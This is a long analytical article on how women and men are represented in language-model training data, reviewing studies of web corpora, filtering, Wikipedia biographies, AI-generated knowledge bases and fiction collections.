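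The usual explanation for why "female" appears more often than "male" is markedness, the tendency to state a gender when it seems unexpected. *ROBBIE* suggests that writers treat men as the default and use "female" to signal an exception. This idea has two versions. In the first, what counts as unexpected depends on the setting, so people write "female carpenter" but also "male nurse". In the second, women are the marked case in every setting, because readers assume a person is a man until told otherwise.

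Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested whether people mention a worker's gender more often when it is unusual for the occupation. The title refers to an experiment in which people asked to identify a banana almost always mentioned its color if it was blue but never if it was yellow. The researchers searched 119 billion words of Reddit threads and 3 billion words of Wikipedia for 37 occupations, using grammar software to find where words such as "male" or "female" described the worker. They then compared how often this happened with each occupation's share of women in 2023 US labor statistics.

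If writers point out a worker's gender when it is unusual for the occupation, they should mention gender more often for lopsided occupations than for balanced ones. Ju and colleagues found almost no such relationship, with correlations of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). On Reddit, however, writers mentioned gender more often the more women an occupation had, with a correlation of about 0.5. This held for mentions of "female" and, slightly less strongly, "male". The researchers conclude that occupations with many women make people think about gender in general.

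This is weaker evidence against the first version than it seems. Suppose 30 of 1,000 carpenters mentioned are women, as are 250 of 1,000 chefs. If writers mark half of the women carpenters and a tenth of the women chefs as female, "female carpenter" appears 15 times and "female chef" 25 times. Writers are five times as likely to mark a woman in the job where women are rarer, yet "female carpenter" still appears less often. Counting total mentions of gender can therefore miss the effect. It would be better to measure how often writers mark the women in each job, but nobody can observe this directly because "the carpenter" doesn't reveal a gender. Ju and colleagues used labor statistics instead, which assumes that the carpenters people discuss on Reddit resemble those employed in the United States.

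In the Reddit threads they explored, most examples about occupations such as nursing were derogatory or sexually explicit. They then coded a sample of 80 threads by hand and again found that offensive language was more common around jobs dominated by women. Other threads discussed the gender balance of a profession, or patients who preferred a nurse of their own gender. A high count of "female" can therefore come partly from text that demeans women, so it is poor evidence that a corpus represents them well.

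Occupations can't explain the whole reversal. "Female" has its largest lead over "male" in Wikipedia, where the correlation with the share of women in a job is very weak, so much of that lead must come from other uses of the word.

A much larger body of text supports the second version, that people assume someone is a man by default. In *Based on Billions of Words on the Internet, People = Men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) used 630 billion words from the web and treated two words as similar if they tend to appear in similar contexts. *Llama 2* reports that they found words for people in general, such as "person", to be more similar to words for men than to words for women.

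A default of this kind would give writers a reason to add "female" when they mean a woman. A frequency count would miss it, since "person" could appear in contexts similar to those of "man" even in a corpus with equal numbers of "he" and "she". But the study measured similarity between contexts and did not test when writers add an adjective. Markedness remains a plausible explanation for why "female" leads, but no one has yet shown how much of the lead it explains.

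### What filtering does to the balance

Developers discard most of the web before training, and their filters remove more text on some subjects than on others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner, sorted them into 50 topics, and ran ten common filters on a random page from each site. Their results show which subjects and occupations lose text, but they chose not to infer anyone's gender, so any effect on the balance between women and men has to be inferred.

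One filter used rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model. These rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that contain too few common English words. They removed 47% of pages in a topic whose most typical words were "fashion" and "women", the highest rate of any topic, and 19% of pages about law. Across all topics, they removed 26% of pages from individuals' websites and 28% from organizations' websites.

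Lucy and colleagues looked at pages from heavily filtered topics and found lists of products and specifications, and much of the original content had probably been pictures. Such pages may contain "women" many times and "she" hardly ever, so removing them could lower the count of female nouns and leave the pronoun ratio almost unchanged. The rules therefore didn't necessarily remove half of the text about women.

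Other filters score each page by how closely it resembles text that developers consider good. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, which would take about 10% from every group if scores were unrelated to group. A filter trained to recognize Wikipedia removed 20% of the pages of people who called themselves "momma" and 19% of those who used "mama". When the researchers instead kept only the highest-scoring tenth, a filter trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of the pages of game developers and 35% of those of data scientists. Both kinds of filtering could plausibly tilt a corpus toward men.

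But a filter that checks whether a page is in English had the opposite effect, keeping 29% of the pages of people who called themselves "mummy". The direction of the effect seems to depend on the filter, and developers usually apply several in a row.

Filtering can change the overall ratio of "he" words to "she" words even when the ratio within each topic stays the same. Suppose that news pages contain 600 "he" words and 300 "she" words, and family blogs contain 200 and 300. The combined ratio is 800:600, or 1.33:1. If a filter then removes 10% of the news and 50% of the blogs, without regard to gender, 640 "he" words and 420 "she" words remain, and the ratio rises to 1.52:1.

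The Reddit pages in the first table are weak evidence that something similar happens in practice. OpenWebText2 depends on which pages Reddit users chose to link to. It has a higher share of documents with "he" words than Common Crawl (52.5% against 47.9%) and a lower share with "she" words (23.6% against 26.6%). The choice of pages probably explains this pattern. Document length alone can't, because longer documents would tend to raise both shares. But the two collections also differ in date and processing, so a proper test would apply the same word lists to one crawl before and after each filter.

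The closest thing to a direct result is about images rather than text. Lucy and colleagues cite a study by Hong and colleagues, in which a filter for captioned images excluded data from older women and younger men at higher rates. Comparing only the totals for women and men could miss this, because the two losses can partly cancel out.

Meta did no additional filtering of the Llama 2 data for toxic content, partly because such filters can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. *Llama 2* gives other reasons too, including that a model trained on hateful text can learn to detect it. This avoided one possible source of imbalance, but the corpus still had a ratio of 1.78:1.

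### Counting newer corpora

The counts from 2022 and 2023 cover corpora that developers have since replaced. Similar counts are hard to find in recent model reports or for newer corpora such as FineWeb and DCLM (two large filtered web collections), Dolma 3, and Common Corpus (a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text). For Olmo 3, for example, Gadhia and colleagues counted words in the post-training data but not in the far larger pretraining mix. They mention a study by Thaler and colleagues of how Dolma links gender to occupations.

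The old ratios may not hold for newer mixes, which use different filters and different proportions of each topic. Either change could move the ratio up or down. The best guess for a new English web corpus is still that male pronouns outnumber female ones, since they do in every web collection above. Only a new count can settle whether the ratio is nearer 1.5:1 or 2.5:1.

Researchers can now count words in some open corpora without downloading the text. Infini-gram is a searchable index that returns the number of times a string occurs in a corpus. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the method and uses it to count phrases in the Pile and in version 1.7 of Dolma. The index is case-sensitive, so researchers have to look up "he" and "He" separately and add the results. They also have to search for contractions such as "he's" with both straight and curly apostrophes. These counts are enough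 to calculate the ratio of "he" to "she", but calculating a rate also requires the size of the indexed corpus, which is about 383 billion tokens for the Pile and 2.6 trillion for Dolma.

The result is a count of occurrences, so it can be compared with the figures in *MISGENDERED* but not with the document shares in *ROBBIE*. The index stores tokens instead of whole words, and a rare word that begins with "he" may be split so that its first piece looks like the pronoun. Reading a few hundred matches would show how often this happens. *Who Put the I in AI?* uses Dolma 1.7 only as an approximation of the text that trained OLMo 2. Dolma 1.7 is an even poorer guide to Dolma 3, which has a different mix of sources.

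## Measuring encyclopedias

Encyclopedias make up a very small part of a modern pretraining corpus, but researchers have studied their gender balance closely, mostly in Wikipedia. About one in five biographies in the English Wikipedia is about a woman, and people disagree about how much higher that share should be.

### Counting biographies with Wikidata

Most counts rely on Wikidata, a free database of facts for Wikipedia and its sister projects that software can search. Each person has an item with fields such as date of birth, citizenship and "sex or gender", and links to the person's article in each language edition. For example, a researcher can select every person who has an article in the French Wikipedia and count the values in the gender field. Humaniki, a public tool that TexLibris describes, does this for hundreds of languages.

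The gender field seems reliable for people with an English article. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) checked 500 English biographies by hand and found no errors in the field.

The gender field is much less complete for Wikidata as a whole, which also covers people without a Wikipedia article. For *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) downloaded 6.5 million items for people in August 2026 and found a gender for 80.3% of them. Women made up 28.7% of that group. Their share of all 6.5 million would be 23% if none of the remaining people were women and 43% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but Kronk's tests showed that the missing values are not random, so the true share could well differ from 28.7%. The download may also have been incomplete, since *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh,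 Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that people make up about 10% of Wikidata's 113 million items, or roughly 11 million.

Missing gender entries can also change a percentage, depending on whether the total includes them. Martel and Villeneuve's *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources* reports that 20.9% of people in Wikidata in June 2024 were women and 60.3% were men. Nearly a fifth had no stated gender, and leaving them out raises women's share to 25.7%.

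Wikidata lists trans women and trans men separately from "female" and "male", so a count of "female" omits trans women. Few items have a value other than "female" or "male" (0.13% of biographies in the English Wikipedia, by Martel and Villeneuve's count), and many studies drop those that do.

### One biography in five

Volunteers in WikiProject Women in Red, who write Wikipedia articles about women who don't yet have one, publish regular counts of biographies in the English edition. On June 20, 2026, it had 2,135,812 biographies, of which 435,186 (20.38%) were about women, a male-to-female ratio of about 3.9:1.

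| Date | Biographies | About women | Women's share of the increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 1,299,047 | 15.84% | – |
| January 2018 | 1,509,348 | 17.37% | 26.8% |
| December 2019 | 1,678,323 | 18.18% | 25.4% |
| January 2022 | 1,865,516 | 19.11% | 27.4% |
| January 2024 | 1,978,991 | 19.72% | 29.8% |
| December 2025 | 2,107,089 | 20.27% | 28.7% |
| June 2026 | 2,135,812 | 20.38% | 28.5% |

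The first row is doubtful, because another count already gave 1.45 million biographies for October 2014, so some of the early rise may come from gaps in the data.

The share of biographies about women rises slowly because few biographies are added each year compared with the number that already exist. In 2025 the edition added about 64,000, of which 28% were about women. If it added the same number and mix every year, the share would take about 47 years to reach 25%. It could not pass 28% unless a larger proportion of new biographies were about women.

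*Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) combined Wikidata with other sources, including DBpedia (a database extracted from Wikipedia), and arrived at about 17%. The Women in Red series stood at 20% around the same time. This three-point difference between methods is as large as eight years of change in that series, so mixing figures from different methods is risky when describing a trend.

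Women's share of biographies also varies widely by period and profession. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, women are the subjects of 11.9% of biographies of people born before 1907 and 24.9% of those of living people. Sport accounts for much of the remaining gap among younger people. Women in Red cites a 2023 analysis by Andrew Gray, which found that women made up 24.5% of living biography subjects born in the 1990s, but 50.5% when athletes were excluded. Athletes were the subjects of about 85% of the biographies in that age group.

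By Gray's counts, women make up 32% of living people of all ages in professions other than sport. Their share is close to half only among people born since 1990, who are a small part of the total. Huq and Ciampaglia overstate this result when they write that women make up half of the whole group.

Other large editions are close to the English one. Martel and Villeneuve give 20.0% for the French Wikipedia in June 2024, when the English edition was at 19.8%. Huq and Ciampaglia cite a range of 17% to 23% for seven editions, including Arabic, Polish, Russian and Spanish. Wikimedia Norge's *Gender gap* page gives 18% for Norwegian.

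The Welsh Wikipedia is an exception. *Global gender differences in Wikipedia readership* (2020) reports that most of its biographies are about women. A group of editors can change the share of biographies about women much more easily in a small edition than in a large one. Adding 7,000 women to an edition with 10,000 biographies, 18% of them about women, would raise that share to 52%, but would raise the English edition's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

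Traditional reference works generally have a smaller share of women than Wikipedia. Martel and Villeneuve used Wikidata's links to 80 of these works and found that women made up an average of 14% of the people in them, with 11% for *Encyclopædia Britannica*, 6% for the *Dictionary of Canadian Biography* and 27% for its New Zealand counterpart. They caution that Wikidata covers only part of most of these works, so the exact figures depend on which entries people have linked.

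### Biographies, words and links

Women's share of biographies is a poor measure of how much of an encyclopedia's text is about them. Suppose that 80 articles about men average 400 words and receive ten links each from other articles, while 20 articles about women average 600 words and receive five links each. Women then have 20% of the biographies, 27% of the words and 11% of the links.

| Quantity | Men | Women | Women's share |
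|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Words in those biographies | 32,000 | 12,000 | 27% |
| Links to those biographies | 800 | 100 | 11% |

Counting pronouns measures something different from counting biographies. A woman's biography may use "he" for her husband or colleagues, and articles about films, battles and towns also mention women and men. The pronoun ratio for English Wikipedia, 2.75:1 by document share, is therefore consistent with the ratio of 3.9:1 for biographies.

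There is some evidence that articles about women can be longer than articles about men. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of biology professors at American research universities, which found that women's biographies tended to be longer than those of men whose research was cited about as much. We can't assume the same of people in other occupations or periods.

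For a language model, the number of words matters more than the number of articles. Links help human readers find other articles, but a model trained on plain text is given only the words of a link.

### How articles about women differ

Biographies can also describe women and men differently, which is closer to stereotyping than to a representation gap. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) found that biographies of women contained more about family, relationships and gender than those of men. It also found that writers tended to use abstract terms for the good qualities of men and the bad qualities of women. Abstract wording makes a quality sound permanent, as in "she is dishonest" instead of "she lied about the grant".

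That study and an earlier one, *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015), also found differences in the network of links between biographies. Both attribute some of the differences to the lives Wikipedia describes. A queen's marriage may be the main reason historians write about her, so a count of the word "married" cannot by itself show that an editor was biased. Both studies are about a decade old, and Wikipedia has since added hundreds of thousands of biographies.

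Wikipedia groups related articles under labels called categories. In *Scientists & Women Scientists*, Warburton, Kemp and Frermann (2025) collected about 16,000 English Wikipedia categories from 2020 with names that included "men", "male", "women" or "female", and checked whether each had a counterpart for the other gender. More categories existed only for women than only for men, and subject headings from the US Library of Congress were even more lopsided. Categories for nationalities and ethnic groups almost always came in pairs.

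Women tended to have a separate category in jobs that people believe men dominate. These beliefs matched the categories better than the actual share of women in each job did. However, the comparison for Wikipedia covers 37 jobs, and Warburton and colleagues describe the evidence as positive but not strong.

Something in the text of Wikipedia articles other than these categories must explain why more of them contain "female" than "male". The usual pair of category names is "women scientists" and "male scientists", so the categories would add more to the count of "male" than to that of "female".

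### Koren's case for 25%

In *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, Koren (2025) argues for measuring women's share of biographies against a baseline lower than the 50% that campaigns to close the gap often imply.

The share of women in an encyclopedia should rise as it loosens its criteria for inclusion and covers more people. A list of the 50 most influential people in history would contain few women, because most societies kept women out of positions of influence. A list of everyone who has ever lived, about 117 billion people, would be close to half women.

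To see how fast it rises, Koren counted the women in five lists of essential subjects that Wikipedia editors maintain.

| List | People | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Vital articles, level 3 | 110 | 8.2% |
| Articles every Wikipedia should have | 203 | 5.4% |
| The same list, expanded | 1,919 | 9.8% |
| Vital articles, level 4 | 1,955 | 10.2% |
| Vital articles, level 5 | 14,645 | 16.8% |

Koren then assumed the rest of the curve, setting the share of women at 20% for 117,000 people and adding five percentage points for every tenfold increase, which leads to 50% at 117 billion. By this curve, English Wikipedia, with about two million biographies, should have a little over 25% women. The current share is about 0.8 of that figure, compared with 0.4 of the share expected if women and men were equally represented.

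The general idea is sensible, but the 25% figure is weak. The longest list has less than 1% as many people as English Wikipedia, so the estimate depends nearly entirely on the assumed part of the curve. If the share instead kept rising as fast as it does between the last two levels of vital articles, it would reach about 33% at two million people. Koren admits the exercise is "rather pseudo-scientific".

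The lists may also share the bias they are supposed to reveal, since Wikipedia editors wrote them. Koren thinks they are curated too carefully for that to matter much, but even careful editors depend on histories that often left women out.

The longer lists also contain more recent people. Only one of the 110 people in the shortest list was born after 1922, while 39% of those in the longest were born in 1922 or later. Women's share may therefore rise as much because the subjects are more recent as because the bar for inclusion is lower. Koren does not adjust for birth year, occupation or country, so the analysis can't show whether editors treat comparable women and men alike.

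### Do editors hold women to a higher standard?

Researchers compare people with similar records. Under Wikipedia's rules, a person is notable enough for an article if they have received substantial coverage in several reliable, independent sources.

*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* found that women with articles were on average more notable than men with articles, and interpreted this as a sign that women are held to a higher standard. According to Huq and Ciampaglia, it measured notability by how many language editions covered a person and how many web search results they had. They object that search results need not be reliable sources and that editors may judge notability differently.

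Averages can also mislead. If thousands of obscure male footballers qualify for articles under the same rules as everyone else, they will lower the average for men even if no editor has treated a woman unfairly.

Studies that start with a whole profession avoid this problem because they include people who have no article. PsyPost reports that earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found that male academics were about twice as likely as female academics to have a biography. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, also concludes that women are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men.

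But newer results show the opposite in some fields. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar listed 2,104 women and 3,721 men in American biology departments. The women were less likely than the men to have a biography until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. Women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than men with biographies, which suggests that men in this field now have to meet a higher standard to get one.

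Women in Red probably contributed to the change, since its members created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. Bayer and Czarking0 also report a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, which found that women in science and technology were more likely than their male colleagues to have a German Wikipedia article, with no difference in other fields. But professors are a tiny part of Wikipedia, so women could still be underrepresented overall.

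Other researchers have examined deletions. Any editor can nominate an article for deletion, and volunteers then debate whether to keep it, delete it or merge it into another article. Francesca Tripodi studied 22,174 biographies nominated between 2017 and 2020. According to Huq and Ciampaglia's summary of the results, women's biographies were more likely than men's to be nominated but also more likely to survive nomination. Tripodi concluded that editors often mistake notable women for people who don't qualify for an article.

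Huq and Ciampaglia criticize that study for ignoring how long each article had existed, since new articles are shorter and more vulnerable to deletion. They followed almost two million biographies from 2001 to 2023 and used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. After accounting for whether the subject was alive and when the article appeared, they found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion 26% faster than men's.

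| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies in the data | 390,962 | 1,584,817 |
| Nominated for deletion | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Deleted, as a share of nominations with a known outcome | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| Deleted, as a share of all biographies | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The last row combines the two effects. Editors nominated a larger share of women's biographies than men's for deletion, but were less likely to delete a nominated biography if it was about a woman. Overall, they still deleted a slightly larger share of women's biographies.

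Deletions have little effect on the overall gap. If editors had deleted women's biographies at the same overall rate as men's, about 1,700 more would have survived. Reaching Koren's 25% with the same total number of biographies would take nearly 99,000 more about women. Huq and Ciampaglia warn that their data may miss many biographies, but even several times as many deletions would account for only a small part of the shortage. Most of it must come from articles that nobody wrote or that editors rejected as drafts. One rejected draft was about the physicist Donna Strickland, who had no article when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018.

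Nor does faster nomination prove prejudice. The model did not adjust for occupation, and editors may nominate some professions more often than others. Huq and Ciampaglia cite other studies with mixed results:

- Lemieux and colleagues found that women scholars with high media coverage were more likely to lose their articles on the grounds that it was "too soon" for one, a pattern they did not find for men.
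- Martini found longer and more contentious debates about women in the German Wikipedia.
- Worku and colleagues found no systematic bias in decisions about topics of interest to women or men, but they did not examine which articles editors chose to nominate.

When editors merged a woman's biography into another article or redirected readers elsewhere, the destination was a man's biography about 20% of the time. The reverse happened in less than 2% of cases. A count of biographies no longer includes a woman whose article was merged or redirected, but a count of words or names may still include mentions of her in an article about her husband or colleague.

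### How much Wikipedia counts in training

Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the tokens in the Dolma 3 Mix but had a weight of 3% in GPT-3's training. Developers can give a small source extra weight by repeating it.

Even then, Wikipedia only slightly affects the overall balance. Suppose Wikipedia has 2.75 "he" words for every "she" word, the rest of the corpus has 1.80, and these words are equally common in both. If Wikipedia made up 3% of the training text, the combined ratio would be 1.82 to 1.

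Wikipedia probably has more influence on which people a model describes accurately, because models tend to be more accurate about people their training text mentions often. For a little-known chemist, a Wikipedia article and its copies on other sites could make up much of what a corpus contains about them. Kronk cites an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts, which found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini quoted or paraphrased Wikipedia for 58% of definitional and factual questions. The analysis doesn't show how much of that material came from training, since assistants can also look up web pages.

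### Reference works written by AI

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-generated rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025. Triedman and Mantzarlis (*What did Elon change?*, 2025) found that its articles were much longer than Wikipedia's but often closely derived from them. Nobody seems to have published a count of the women in Grokipedia. Women's share of its biographies may well be close to Wikipedia's if it covers the same people, but longer articles could change the balance of words and pronouns between women and men.

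Researchers have counted women and men in GPTKB, a database of facts extracted from OpenAI models. Software prompts a model for facts about one subject, then for facts about each new subject that appears in the answers. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes the first version, which used GPT-4o mini. The gender field in that version had about 15,000 female values and 8,000 male ones, a male-to-female ratio of 0.53:1. But 47% of the people's first names were male and 37% were female, a ratio of 1.27:1.

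The most likely reason is that the model stated gender more often for women than for men. In version 1.5, which used GPT-4.1, Ghosh and colleagues counted 196,000 female and 168,000 male values, but only about 22% of the people had any stated gender. They suggest that the model gives gender mainly where it is relevant to why someone is known. If so, the counts reflect whose gender is stated more than how many women and men the model covers. This also weakens their finding that ChatGPT was wrong to answer that it would know of more men than women.

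Their comparison with Wikidata also needs care, because they cite Yunus and colleagues for a figure of about 0.2 women per man, while Kronk's data gives 0.4.

Both versions also identify people largely by name, so two people with the same name can share one entry and one person can have several. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a newer version, built from GPT-5.1, that tries to resolve such cases and has about 1.6 million entries for people, places and other things. Inferring gender from first names in all three versions would introduce errors but give a fairer comparison than using the gender field.

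## Measuring books

Most counts show more men than women in books, but the ratio varies widely. It is about 1.4:1 for pronouns in a collection of recent self-published fiction and about 3.5:1 for named characters in a sample of older fiction. The researchers counted different things, and the books differ in period, genre and author.

### Which books models have learned from

The table gives an example of each main kind of collection. The sizes of Project Gutenberg and Books3 come from *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025). The size of BookCorpus comes from *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019), and the size of the Harvard books comes from *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025).

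| Collection | Kind | Size | Dates and genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | Free online library | About 70,000 books | Mostly out of copyright, with much fiction |
| BookCorpus | Self-published e-books | 800 million words | Recent fiction |
| Books3 | Pirated e-books | About 200,000 books | Mainly recent books |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | Scanned books from Harvard Library | 983,004 volumes | Mostly 1820–1920, on all subjects, in over 250 languages |

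Madhusudan and colleagues checked Books3 and Project Gutenberg for 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. Books3 had 59% of the novels from the 1950s and 92% of those from the 2000s. Project Gutenberg had less than 8% from any decade, and some of those matches may be older books with the same title, since most of the bestsellers are still in copyright.

Books carried far more weight in GPT-3's training than in Dolma. If all 242 billion tokens of the Harvard collection were added to the Dolma 3 Mix, they would make up about 4% of it.

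### Named characters in Gutenberg fiction

Nagaraj and Kejriwal (2022), in *Robust Quantification of Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature*, started with 3,036 English books from Project Gutenberg by 142 authors. They kept 2,426 works of fiction from 1800 to 1950, including some plays and poems, and processed each in four steps:

1. Software split the text into sentences.
2. A name-recognition program picked out the names of people, as opposed to places or organizations.
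3. Another program compared the names in each book and merged those that looked alike. Its similarity score is twice the number of matching letters and other symbols, divided by the total number in both names. "Darcy" and "Mr. Darcy" score 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7.
4. A database of first names supplied a gender for each character.

They tested these steps on small samples. The name-recognition program found 71 of the 72 main characters in four books, and 72 of 76 merged pairs and 99 of 100 genders were correct. These tests are easier than the task itself, because main characters are the hardest to miss and checking only merged pairs can't show how often the software counted one person twice. The companion paper *Dataset for studying gender disparity in English literary texts* (2022) calls the 99% a preliminary estimate, since the books have more than 50,000 characters.

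They then measured the male share of each book in three ways and averaged the results over all books.

| Measure | All books | Books by men | Books by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different named characters | 78% | 79% | 64% |
| Mentions of characters by name | 74–78% | 79% | 64% |
| Pronouns | 74% | 64% | 54% |

The pronoun figures can't all be right. An average over all books must fall between the averages for men's and women's books, and 74% is higher than both. Nagaraj and Kejriwal have published their counts for every book, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

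The average book has 32 named male characters and 9 female ones, a ratio of about 3.6:1. The university's press release, Abu-Zahra (2022), *AI study finds that males are represented four times more than females*, rounded this up to four. The ratio is 4:1 only in books by men, which average 32 male characters and 8 female ones. In books by women it is 1.8:1 (38 male and 21 female), but only 14 of the 142 authors were women, so a few prolific writers could strongly affect that figure.

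These books are also a small part of Project Gutenberg. Gerlach and Font-Clos (2020), in *A Standardized Project Gutenberg Corpus for Statistical Analysis of Natural Language*, warn that most studies of the library either use hand-picked books, which can bias the results, or prepare the text inconsistently. Kejriwal and Nagaraj (2024), in *Quantifying Gender Disparity in Pre-Modern English Literature using Natural Language Processing*, again found a significant gap in 2,443 texts, but their sample is similar in size and source to the earlier one, so the study is more a refinement than an independent check.

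### Is recent fiction closer to balance?

Tan and Celis counted the sentences that contain a male pronoun ("he", "him" or "his") or a female one ("she", "her" or "hers") in four corpora. Repeating a pronoun within a sentence doesn't add to the count, just as repeating one within a document doesn't add to document share. One Billion Word is a collection of news text. WebText consists of pages linked from Reddit, and OpenAI had released only a sample of it.

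| Corpus | Sentences with male pronouns | Sentences with female pronouns | Male-to-female ratio (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 18,700,000 | 13,500,000 | 1.39:1 |
| WebText (sample) | 299,000 | 95,500 | 3.13:1 |
| One Billion Word | 5,370,000 | 1,620,000 | 3.31:1 |
| Wikipedia | 16,300,000 | 4,820,000 | 3.38:1 |

BookCorpus is much closer to balance than the other three, and it also seems closer than the Gutenberg sample. Its male share is 58%, compared with 74% for pronouns in the Gutenberg books, or about 64% if the figures by author are the correct ones. The comparison is rough because one study added up sentences and the other averaged books.

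Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with when the books appeared. Electrostani's *Gendered Pronouns in Early 20th Century Fiction* (2026) shows that genre alone can produce enormous differences. Zane Grey's *The Young Pitcher*, a school sports story, has 630 male pronouns for every female one, and Ernest Hemingway's *Men Without Women* has 11.4 for every female one. Female pronouns outnumber male ones by 3.2 to 1 in *Anne of Green Gables* and by 13.1 to 1 in Dorothy Richardson's *Pointed Roofs*, which is set in a girls' boarding school. Even Grey wrote a novel with 2.4 female pronouns for every male one. If BookCorpus contains a lot of romance, that could explain its narrow gap without any general change in fiction.

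Fiction also affects a corpus's male-to-female ratio more than its size suggests, because it contains so many pronouns. The early language model BERT was trained on Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and BookCorpus (0.8 billion). BookCorpus supplied less than a quarter of the words but, by Tan and Celis's counts, 74% of the sentences with female pronouns. Adding it to Wikipedia lowers the ratio from 3.38:1 to 1.91:1. To predict how a book collection will change the overall ratio, a developer should therefore weight it by its number of pronouns rather than tokens.

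### English fiction since 1800

The best evidence on change over time comes from HathiTrust, a digital library of books scanned from university collections. Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, studied 104,000 works of fiction, nearly all from 1780 to 2007. They used software called BookNLP to find the characters and collect the words attached to each one, such as verbs for their actions and adjectives describing them. They then calculated what share of these words were attached to women, leaving out characters of unknown gender.

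Women's share of the words describing characters fell for about a century. In *The Gender Balance of Fiction, 1800-2007*, an analysis of 93,708 volumes, Underwood and Bamman (2016) put it at 40% or more for most of the nineteenth century and about 30% in the 1950s and 1960s. The male-to-female ratio therefore rose from 1.5:1 or less to about 2.3:1. After 1970, women's share rose almost to its earlier level.

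Part of the decline came from a change in who wrote novels. Women wrote roughly half of the fiction titles around 1850 but only a quarter around 1950. Male authors gave between a quarter and a third of their description to female characters, while female authors divided theirs almost equally between women and men. A rough calculation shows the effect of this change. If books by men gave female characters 30% of the description and books by women gave them 50%, their overall share would be 40% when women wrote half of the books and 35% when women wrote a quarter. That fall of five percentage points is about half of the observed drop. Underwood and colleagues also found a slight decline within books by men and within books by women, so authorship can't be the whole explanation.

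University libraries may have bought an unusual selection of books. To check, the researchers sampled four years of fiction listed in the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*. Only 56% of those books were in HathiTrust, but the decline in women authors was at least as steep in the sample as in HathiTrust. The decline in description of women also appeared in a separate collection of prominent, mostly American novels.

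Stuhler (2024), in *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, measured who interacts with whom in 87,531 works from HathiTrust. In the average book, 38.9% of the actions between recurring characters were by one man toward another, and 11.4% were by one woman toward another. The rest were between a man and a woman. If both participants in each action are counted, men make up 64% of the total, a ratio of about 1.8:1. That is close to the results for description, but those results come from much of the same text.

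Nagaraj and Kejriwal, by contrast, found almost no change, with a male share of 75–80% from 1800 to 1950. Their data was less suited to the question because it lacked publication dates. They instead assigned all of an author's books to the year in which that author published most.

The HathiTrust results also suggest that the sample exaggerates the gap in fiction as a whole, because only a tenth of its authors were women. If women had written a quarter of the books, the 79% and 64% in the table above would average 75%, or a ratio of 3:1. If they had written half, the ratio would be about 2.5:1. Both estimates assume that the 14 women in the sample wrote like other women of their time.

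### Children's books

Studies of children's books usually count protagonists. *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* (Casey, Novick and Lourenco, 2021) classified 3,280 books from 1960 to 2020 that had a single male or female main character. It also summarizes an older study by McCabe and colleagues of 5,618 books from 1900 to 2000. Live Science gives the overall ratio for the older study.

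| Period | Male-to-female ratio (protagonists) | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 1.6:1 | McCabe and colleagues |
| 1990–1999 | About 1.2:1 | McCabe and colleagues |
| Last ten years to 2020 | 1.22:1 | Casey and colleagues |
| Last five years to 2020 | 1.12:1 | Casey and colleagues |

In Casey and colleagues' sample, the gap narrowed steadily, including after 2000. The similar figures for the 1990s and the 2010s don't mean that progress stopped, because they come from different kinds of samples. McCabe and colleagues used award winners, a library catalog and one popular series, while Casey and colleagues searched for books on sale online.

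Much of the remaining gap comes from animals and objects. In fiction with human protagonists, the ratio of male to female protagonists was 0.95:1, statistically indistinguishable from parity. For non-human protagonists, such as bears and trucks, it was 3.09:1. Women wrote about more girls and women than boys and men when their protagonists were human (0.75:1), but they made most non-human protagonists male (2.27:1).

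Casey and colleagues left out 2,801 books because those books had several main characters. They acknowledge that girls may be more common in such stories, in which case their ratios overstate the gap. *Rates of gender representation in children's literature across cultures* compared Casey and colleagues' data with 437 bestselling children's books from China and found a male majority in the Chinese books too.

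### What copyright leaves out

Developers who want to avoid legal disputes can use books whose copyright has expired. In the United States in 2026, that generally means books published before 1931. The books in such a collection are old, but they aren't necessarily spread evenly over time. Cargnelutti and colleagues found usable dates for about two-thirds of the Harvard collection. Of the dated volumes, 89% came from 1820 to 1920, and more than half came from 1880 to 1910.

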